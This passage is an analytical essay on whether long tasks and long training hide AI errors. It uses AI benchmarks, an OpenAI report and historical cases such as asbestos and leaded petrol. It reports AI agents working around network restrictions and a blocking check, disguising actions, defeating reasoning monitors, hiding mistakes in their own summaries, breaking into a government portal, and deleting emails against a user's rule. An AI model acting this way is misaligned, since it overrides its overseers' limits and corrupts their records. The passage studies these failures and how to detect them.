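Extra working time didn't reliably help. The agents revised their programs over many rounds, and in several set-ups the worst gaps widened as the rounds went on. These rounds are the closest SpecBench comes to longer training, because the agent keeps changing its work to raise the visible score. But the model itself learns nothing from one round to the next, and the researchers trained no models. The results show what happens when people give existing agents bigger jobs and keep testing them in the same way.

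The remedy for those jobs is fairly easy. The held-out tests exposed the errors as soon as the program was finished, so nobody had to wait for a customer to complain. In the migration, replaying last year's work on the new database would expose errors in a similar way, though it would miss the deletion unless some of that work used the old audit records.

### A model trained for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, bears more directly on the question about training. It is about an internal model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

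OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not detected. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post a result only on an internal channel, but the task's public instructions were to publish it. The model spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on its network access, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, an automatic check blocked the model from getting at other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check.

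A 30-minute test would have recorded no breach by the new model or the older ones, so the developer would have had no reason to treat them differently. OpenAI doesn't say how long its earlier tests ran, but it warns that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does. It now wants tests to last as long as real use.

Persistence can also expose an error in an agent's goal. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" lead to the same actions in an agent that stops at the first obstacle, but to different actions in one that keeps trying. A developer who trained a model to persist, and rewarded it only for finishing, could strengthen the first goal without seeing any difference on short tests. OpenAI doesn't describe the training in enough detail to show that this happened.

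Forgetting is another possible cause. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Forgetting might explain the published result, where the model followed one instruction and broke another. It doesn't explain the disguised step well, because the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the check.

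The tests missed this behaviour even though the model made no attempt to hide it from the user. It is more likely that the tests never put the model in a situation like this for long enough than that the model deceived its testers. That is better news, because a developer can lengthen a test. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that people noticed these escapes largely because the model was using them to deliver finished work. If it had also escaped for other reasons, OpenAI might not have found out. The known cases therefore overrepresent escapes that the model made openly.

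OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks fine. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. A replay can't recreate the original conditions exactly, so the model might not have tried the same thing again. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

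Tests built from past incidents are good at catching repeats. OpenAI also says that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the lessons carried over to some extent. Mowshowitz is less confident. He argues that patching one incident after another leaves the underlying tendency in place, and that it will return when a smarter model finds a way around the patches. We can't tell which view is right from a few weeks of limited use or from a report that doesn't give rates.

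It is also unclear how much of the problem came from training on long tasks. The model was more capable than earlier ones and worked for longer, and OpenAI had trained it differently. The company doesn't compare it with an equally capable model trained on shorter tasks. The report does show that a developer can train a model for long tasks, run its usual tests and miss serious misbehaviour that appears during ordinary use.

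### Rules that lose their hold

OpenAI gave no figures for how badly its models forgot instructions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure in seven other models. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and at first the agent follows this rule. After some harmless conversation about other things, the user asks it to carry on with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

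The researchers wrote 103 scenarios of this kind, covering areas such as email, files and finance. They ran each one with a short or a long history, and with or without a reminder of the rule when the task resumed. Nobody attacked or misled the agent. For four of the models, the table shows the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, reminder | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder |
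|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

These models broke the rule much more often when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Either condition alone had little effect. Under a stricter count, which includes only cases where the agent obeyed the rule with a reminder and broke it without one, the rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and between 6.8% and 27.8% across all seven models.

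The "long" histories were about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. That is less than a hundredth of the million tokens Ord guessed for a 90-minute software task. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can start early, but not how bad it gets over a full working day.

Shen and colleagues also work out how such lapses add up. If the agent has at least a chance ε of breaking the rule each time the rule matters, then over n such occasions

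chance of at least one breach ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1%, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% after 10 occasions and 63% after 100. If the occasions never end and ε doesn't shrink too fast, a breach is certain. But if an agent's risk started at 1% and halved on each later occasion, its total risk would be at most 2%, however long it worked.

A longer task makes this kind of error more likely, but also easier to see if the tester runs the whole task and checks the rule. The error therefore stays hidden mainly when the test is shorter than the real job.

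The strict count also rules out an ordinary goal error as the main explanation, because an agent that follows the rule after a reminder doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal that conflicts with it. Shen and colleagues fixed most of the problem without retraining the models. Their software, STAR-Guard, stores each safety rule outside the conversation, shows it to the agent again when a related task returns, and checks proposed actions against it. With GPT-5.5, rule-breaking in the long, unreminded condition fell from 12.4% to zero, and safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. A general prompt to remember earlier rules was much less effective. With Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, it reduced rule-breaking from 31.1% to 28.0%, while STAR-Guard reduced it to 1.9%. These results come from the researchers' own benchmark, so other kinds of rules may be harder to store and match.

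A fix like this also makes it harder to learn about a model from its failures on long tasks. Chen and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. If the software drops a rule from its summary, even a model with perfect goals will break that rule.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single "goal drift" score would combine. In commitment drift, the agent's intention is missing from its later contexts. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both still in the context, but the agent loses the link between them. Suppose the company told the migration agent at step 1 to keep all audit records. If the software's summary had dropped that instruction by step 40, that would be commitment drift. If the instruction was still there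 but the agent didn't connect it with a table named "events_old", that would be binding drift. Restoring the instruction would help with commitment drift but might do nothing for binding drift.

Goal drift can also pass from one agent to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise its profits. Recent models held to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see its history, they often continued in the wrong direction. A developer who tested only the strong model from a clean start would miss this. The risk is greatest in long jobs where one model hands work to another, which many companies do to save money.

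Improving agents' memory for goals also carries a risk. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long contexts currently limits the danger from deception and manipulation. Training that stops an agent from forgetting the company's rule could also help an agent with a harmful long-term aim keep pursuing it.

### Consistent and erratic failures

An agent with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way whenever it meets the same situation, whereas a lapse may come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined which kind of failure becomes more common as models think and act for longer. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

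error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of its attempts around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if the mistakes have nothing in common.

For example, we can score each migration attempt 1 if the agent deletes the records and 0 if it keeps them, with 0 as the target. If the agent deletes them in a fraction p of attempts, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and incoherence is 1 − p.

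| Attempts that delete the records | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every case, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Longer attempts tend to come from harder tasks, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer ones were substantially more incoherent, though about as successful. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

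Some researchers conclude that as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, longer tasks would need more test runs. A failure that happens on every attempt shows up in the first run, as long as the test checks for it, but one that happens on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs.

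This doesn't rule out the error that matters most in the migration. In the software tasks, the target was to pass all the unit tests. An agent that deleted records to pass them would have no error by this measure, so its wrong goal would add nothing to bias or variance. Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important, which is consistent with this limitation.

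Incoherence can also overstate how erratic a rare failure is. Suppose the agent deletes old records whenever it falls behind schedule, which happens in one attempt out of ten. The calculation above gives it an incoherence of 90%, the same as for an agent that deletes records equally often but at random, even though a tester who looked at the schedule could predict every deletion.

OpenAI's long-running model is a partial counterexample, since it kept working at one obstacle for an hour. A few incidents can't overturn a pattern across many tasks, but that model was trained for persistence and the ones in the study were not. Developers are trying to make models more consistent over long runs, so the pattern may weaken as they succeed. For now, the study supports the view that longer tasks bring more unpredictable failures, but it provides little evidence about whether longer training does.

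### A penalty on written reasoning

Monitors often rely on what an agent writes while it works. For example, OpenAI's model wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding a check, which made its purpose easy to establish. But a trainer can accidentally destroy this kind of evidence.

Suppose the migration agent takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 jobs and mentions it in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. The trainer tries to penalize shortcuts but mistakenly penalizes reasoning that mentions them. After more training, the agent takes a shortcut in 90 of 1,000 jobs and mentions it in 30 of those 90.

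A trainer who relied on the written reasoning would see shortcuts fall from 80 to 30, but the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention would rise from 20 to 60. In the formula at the start of this section, e would fall only from 10% to 9%, while s, the share of errors that a reader of the reasoning could catch, would fall from 80% to 33%. This could happen because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training with that penalty reinforces both equally.

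OpenAI could easily have made the same mistake with its model. If it had penalised every statement about getting around a check, it might have ended up with a model that got around checks without saying so. According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

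That policy may not be enough. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the same report, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat a monitor reading that reasoning when it has a reason to. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, which is mildly encouraging for long jobs, since an agent that needs its notes for difficult work can't easily keep evidence out of them. But deleting a batch of old records isn't difficult, and an agent could do it without writing anything revealing.

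### Training length, task length or neither

The studies varied different factors, and only a comparison that varied training length can show directly whether longer training hides more errors.

| Finding | What varied | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Longer episodes corrected the shield-collecting error in Monster Gridworld | Length of training episodes | Training length |
| OpenAI's tests missed misbehaviour by a model trained for long tasks | Training, ability and length of use, all at once | Training length (weakly) and task length |
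| The gap between visible and held-out tests grew in SpecBench | Size of the program | Task length |
| Agents broke rules from earlier in the conversation in GHOST | Length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule | Task length |
| Failures became more erratic in the "hot mess" study | Length of reasoning and number of actions | Task length |
| Agents continued another agent's drift | Whose history the agent took over | Neither |
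| Gemini 4 Argon could often defeat a monitor that read its reasoning | Whether the model had a reason to do so | Neither |

The evidence on task length is the strongest, and it comes from several research groups and many models. In most of the experiments, longer tasks produced more failures that a short or narrow test would miss. Tests that didn't grow with the task can explain much of this pattern. SpecBench used about as many visible tests for its largest programs as for its smallest, and any test that ran long enough and checked the rule would catch the lapses in GHOST.

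The two findings on training length could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Longer episodes in the gridworld brought late consequences into the reward and lowered e. At OpenAI, a model trained to persist reached situations that the old tests didn't cover, which would lower s. Hidden errors then rise or fall depending on whether the developer lengthens the tests along with the training.

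Other training choices may matter more than length. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which reinforcement learning after pre-training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The benchmark compared models with and without this training, regardless of episode length. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warned against applying this finding to other models or to future versions of Gemini. If it holds elsewhere, changing the episode length would affect only a small part of what a model learns about how to behave.

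Current models also differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models and found a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a French press report, *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. The test didn't vary task length or training length, so it can't explain the difference. But researchers who compared one company's short-task model with another's long-task model could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of length, so the two copies in the missing experiment would have to start from the same model.

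## Tracing a delayed harm to its cause after release

Some errors will get past any test. Once the migration agent is working for customers, people have to notice the harm, work out what caused it and change the behaviour responsible. Training involves roughly the same steps.

| After release | In training | What the match explains |
|---|---|---|
| A report of harm | The reward | A loss that nobody reports has no effect on later decisions |
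| The monitoring period | The episode | Harm that appears after monitoring stops doesn't count |
| Epidemiology (the study of disease across populations) or forensic logs | The method of assigning credit | Investigators can't identify a cause without something to compare it with |
| Recall, liability or regulation | The policy update | Knowing the cause changes nothing until someone acts on it |

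Suppose an auditor asks for the deleted records on day 180. The customer reports the loss, an engineer finds the command at step 40 in the log, and the developer retrains the agent. A developer who keeps logs for only 90 days can't trace the loss to that command, so the agent can't be retrained on it, as if the episode had ended at day 90.

The developer also needs a reason to act, because the customer bears the loss. Liability provides one by making the developer pay for the loss. Say the shortcut's better test results are worth 0.1 to the developer, and the average loss to the customer is 1.0. If the developer must compensate customers in full, but customers trace only one loss in ten to the agent, the expected compensation is also 0.1 and the developer breaks even on the shortcut. Delay weakens liability further. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year gives a payment due in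 40 years about 2% of its weight, much as a low γ would.

Asbestos and leaded petrol show how long each step can take.

| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| Harm established | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 to 1964 for cancers | 1960s and 1970s |
| First limits | 1931 | 1926, voluntary |
| Ban or phase-out | 1998–99 | From the 1970s |

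### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people in one workroom. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody checked his claim. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories were now said to be doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases.

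Deane had already seen why the harm was easy to miss. Every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, because they are the ones who survived, and she wrote that only comparative death rates could show whether a trade was harmful. Gee and Greenberg call the mistake of judging a trade by its survivors the "pensioners' party fallacy", after the healthy retired workers people at asbestos plants still pointed to in the 1980s.

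The first health survey came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. This was probably an underestimate, because they examined only current workers and missed anyone who had left through illness. Britain introduced dust controls the next year.

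It took 32 years to establish the harm and one year to write rules. After that, the main obstacle was getting people to follow them. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and neglected the people who installed and used asbestos, who were often at greater risk.

When cancers appeared later, researchers had to trace the cause again. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with 20 years' exposure at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. He published the result although the company's directors tried to suppress it. Five years later, a South African study of 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, found that 45 had been exposed to asbestos. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause,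 but Britain did not adopt a full ban until 1998. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided about 34,000 cases in the Netherlands, compared with the 52,600 the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030.

Mesothelioma takes about 40 years on average to appear after asbestos exposure, and lung cancer takes 20 to 25. Delays like these create what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If dust levels halve every ten years and the disease takes 30 years to develop, today's patients breathed eight times as much dust as today's workers do. A company can reply that conditions have improved, and nobody can prove it wrong for another 30 years. Murray made a version of this argument in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century. An AI developer that replaces its model every two months could say the same on day 180, since the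 model that deleted the records is no longer in use and its successor hasn't had time to cause a late loss.

Asbestos also shows that a cause can lack a fixed share of the blame. In later studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50. If the combined figure were 50, removing the asbestos would cut an exposed smoker's risk by 80%, from 50 times the baseline to 10, and removing the smoking would cut it by 90%, from 50 times to 5. These shares add up to 170%. Minsky saw the same difficulty in Friedberg's program, where credit belonged to instructions that worked together. A regulator can still act on either cause, but a court that must divide the damages can't do it with statistics alone.

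### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted an additive to stop engines from knocking and chose tetraethyl lead. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would build up on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, General Motors' chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had no experimental data but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

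Workers who made the additive soon began to die. At one New Jersey plant in October 1924, five died within days and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Deaths like these were easy to link to the factory. Slow poisoning of the public was much harder to see, and it became the main dispute at a conference in Washington in May 1925. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public noticed.

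Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might show harm and asked for long-term research. The Public Health Service never carried out that research, and the seven-month study was treated as final. For the next 40 years, the companies that profited from leaded petrol ran or paid for all the studies of it.

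Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led much of the industry's research, compared workers who handled the additive with other men in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and not very harmful. But the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. Kehoe eventually accepted that he had chosen the wrong controls, and he tested people in a remote Mexican farming village. He found lead in them too, and in their food and utensils. Credit-assignment methods have the same trouble with an agent that always deletes the records, because there are no episodes without the deletion to compare against.

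The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. The main political reason was that lead ruins the catalytic converters required by new pollution rules, not concern for health. The phase-out provided the comparison that had been missing for half a century. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in *World Health Statistics Quarterly*, reports that in national surveys from 1976 onwards, the fall in average blood-lead levels closely matched the fall in the use of leaded petrol.

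Blood lead changes long before the damage it predicts appears. The 1926 committee had already found slight lead storage in the people it examined, so it had an early measure to follow. But there was no institution that would keep taking the measurement and wasn't paid by the seller.

### When change is cheap

The British technology scholar David Collingridge generalised this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology early on but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

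Suppose one customer in 50 has old audit records, the migration agent always deletes them, and an auditor asks for them in one case out of five. If a cautious developer releases the agent to 100 customers and waits for the audits, there is a 67% chance that none of them reports a loss. At 10,000 migrations a year, the developer would almost certainly find out, but by day 180 the agent would have deleted records belonging to about 99 customers, about 20 of whom would eventually need them for an audit.

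Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's claim that a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads better than his claim that its harms are hard to foresee early on. By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. But Henderson had foreseen the harm in 1925, when sales were suspended and there was an alternative. According to a panel by Bill Kovarik in Needleman and Gee's chapter, Midgley had driven a car on a 30% alcohol blend to an engineers' meeting in 1921 and praised the fuel. The decision to make health scientists prove the danger, rather than make the company prove safety, mattered more than ignorance.

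Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because some harms will always be unexpected. For the migration, that could mean keeping a sealed copy of the old database for a year, which would protect the customer even if nobody had thought about audits. A backup like this wouldn't help with a harm that persists, such as the lead that remains in soil decades after leaded petrol was withdrawn.

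### How people learn from late results

People can also learn the wrong lesson when nobody is hiding anything. A factory manager who cuts maintenance gets more output at once, because the staff have more time for production, and the breakdowns come later. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated decision-makers who face this kind of trade-off. They had set out an earlier version of the model in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, where the payoff at time t depends on

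A(t − T),

the effort put into an activity T weeks earlier, while the manager credits it to

A(t − τ),

where τ is the delay the manager believes in.

Suppose maintenance takes 12 weeks to affect output, but the manager thinks it takes two. The manager cuts maintenance in week 1 and restores it in week 10. Output drops in week 13 because of the cut. The manager looks back to week 11, sees plenty of maintenance and concludes that maintenance lowers output.

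Rahmandad and colleagues tested four learning rules, from simple reinforcement to a regression given the correct form of the payoff function. All four reliably found the best allocation when the assumed delay was correct. When it was wrong, learning slowed considerably, however sophisticated the rule, and the simulated manager often failed to settle on an allocation or settled on a worse one. A delay is therefore less damaging if people know how long it is. In the 1925 dispute, Hayhurst expected poisonings within 27 months, and his mistake about the delay led him to count their absence as evidence of safety.

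These were simulations, but experiments with people suggest the same thing. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) asked experienced managers and other participants to run a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies with quick returns, even when those strategies were worse. The managers also trusted their existing beliefs more, so they did worse than the other participants when the task didn't match those beliefs.

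*Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) reports experiments in which each choice earned two equally important scores, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. Participants received their money at the end, so they had no reason to prefer early points, and the display made clear which choice each score belonged to. They still gave the immediate score 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed one in one study and 1.4 times as much in another. In the first study, participants chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option had the larger immediate score, but only 53% of the time when it had the smaller one.

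The bias grew with practice, which is worrying because it suggests that experience alone won't correct it. However, the delay was a single trial, and a model with separate learning rates for immediate and delayed scores fit only about half of the participants better. The experiment shows that people can neglect late information even when attribution is easy, but it can't explain a delay of 40 years in a country with inspectors, courts and medical journals.

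### A lending rule that looks fair

Some delayed harms come from rules that passed their checks when they were introduced. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of a bank that lends according to credit scores. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so the lending rule affects who can borrow later. They asked how requiring the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group would affect a disadvantaged group's average score.

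Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100 (the numbers here are invented). A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest 50%. If the bank lends only to the safest 100, they gain 35 points each on average, and the group's average score rises by 3.5 points. Now suppose the bank must match the 40% approval rate of a larger, richer group. It lends to another 300 people, which raises the approval rate from 10% to 40%, but these borrowers lose 25 points each on average. The group's average score then falls by 4 points from its level before any lending.

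Liu, Dean and colleagues found that a rule of this kind can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the circumstances. The same is true of a rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay. Their point is that equal treatment at the time of the decision doesn't determine what happens afterwards. They don't conclude that fairness rules are harmful.

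The harm is also easy to misattribute. A bank that later sees lower scores in the group may take them as proof that the group was always risky, when the bank's own lending lowered the scores. But someone who knows how scores respond to defaults could calculate the drop before anyone defaults.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that when the agent had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that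 the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

The agent had broken in by the end of the morning, and the delay was in finding the breach and telling people about it. With asbestos disease, the harm itself is delayed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, taken from documents tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The breach happens | 19 June | A few hours at most |
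| OpenAI's security team records it | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | Nine days after the email | About 8 more days |

(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from breach to email instead of 83, because it was still 18 June in the United States.)

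The delay lasted 54 days because nobody noticed the breach. OpenAI had the logs but reviewed them only after another incident in July, when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, it had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of the full release, because every user could see the flattery. Nobody was looking at the agent's behaviour in Australia, and Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. A longer episode wouldn't have helped, but monitoring the run might have. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff.

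OpenAI then took 29 days to disclose the incident, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking takes time, and even after a month the company's first account was wrong. Its email said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among what the agent retrieved. This is a reason to send a quick, provisional warning, because the weakness in the portal was still there when the agency confirmed it on 15 September, and someone else could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

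The break-in was easier to trace to its cause than the harm from asbestos, because OpenAI could see which agent had acted and what it had been trying to do. But a log of commands isn't enough to decide whether the company should change the agent's training, its access to the internet, the monitoring or the people who approved the set-up. If the run was part of training and the agent earned reward for finding the figure, the algorithm would also have made it more likely to break in again, weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew about the first break-in.

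Logs can be misleading if the agent writes part of them. In September OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaviour. In one, IT-Online reports, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training added instructions to their own working summaries to hide mistakes from the user. An investigator who relied on those summaries could miss the mistakes, so a developer also needs to keep the raw record of commands.

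In response, OpenAI blocked live internet access in these research environments, expanded its monitoring and temporarily paused some training. The Australian government responded in November by accepting 18 recommendations (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, and is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. The legislation isn't due in parliament until 2027. The police had not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime to them.

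A duty to report would shorten the 29 days but not the 54, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It might even discourage companies from searching old logs unless the law also required them to look.

### Where training and society differ

Investigators can't rerun Britain's use of asbestos the way a trainer can restore a database and try a different command. They have to find comparisons that already exist, such as workers with four years' exposure and workers with twenty, or blood samples from before and after a change in petrol. Collecting more attempts solves many problems in training, but it is often useless here, and it is also wrong when the material is dangerous.

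People can make up for some of this with causal theories. In September 1854, the London doctor John Snow concluded that a water pump in Broad Street was spreading cholera, because nearly all of the 83 people who had died nearby in the first days of the outbreak had drunk from it. He recommended action on 7 September, and the next day the authorities removed the pump handle, which was a cheap remedy. Most experts then thought cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch didn't announce the bacterium responsible until 1884. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the collection that includes Gee and Greenberg's chapter, treats this as an early use of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act on a serious threat before they have strong proof.

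The principle still requires a comparison of costs. If acting costs C and would prevent a harm H that has probability p, acting is worthwhile on average when

pH > C.

Removing a pump handle was a small step, so weak evidence was enough to justify it. The overseer's forecasts in the migration also relied on comparing the strength of the evidence with the size of the step. A basic learner can't make this comparison, but an agent built on a language model trained on text about audits might be able to.

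Snow's case is a limited guide because cholera appeared within hours, while asbestos disease takes decades. The European Environment Agency's 14 cases are limited too, because it chose them from hazards that had already turned out to be real. It invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms, where precaution had proved unnecessary, but found no suitable examples. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of early warnings are right. They are strong evidence for investigating every credible warning, which nobody did for Murray's patient, and weaker evidence for banning things at the first warning.

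Training also turns every consequence into one number, but people disagree about what should count. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered because it prevented fires. The journal badly underestimated the deaths, but it was right that asbestos had benefits to weigh against them. The lending rule raises a similar dispute over whether equal access to loans now matters more than higher scores later. More data can show what each choice leads to but can't settle which is better. A trainer faces this dispute too, and choosing a reward hides it without resolving it.

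The largest difference may be who receives the signal. In training, a penalty goes directly to the algorithm that changes the policy. The harm from asbestos fell on workers, who had no such power over their employers. Turner Brothers, the company that owned the Rochdale factory, made almost £9 million in its best year, 1965, while the £1 a week it paid to widows of workers with asbestosis had hardly changed since the 1930s. Insurers in the United States and Canada had no better evidence than the government, but they would have had to pay the claims. By 1918, 12 years before the British survey, they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

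For AI, this suggests that a developer who must pay for late losses will have more reason both to look for them and to hide them. When the US Bureau of Mines tested leaded petrol in the 1920s, General Motors paid for the work, the Ethyl Corporation could review the drafts, and even internal letters had to use "ethyl" in place of "lead". The agent in Camera Dropbox blocked the camera for much the same reason. Like the companies, it could do better by interfering with the measurement than by changing what was measured. Liability therefore works best when someone other than the developer holds the records. In the migration, the customer could keep its own copy of the command log, so that an engineer could still find step 40 on day 180 even if the developer wanted to hide it.
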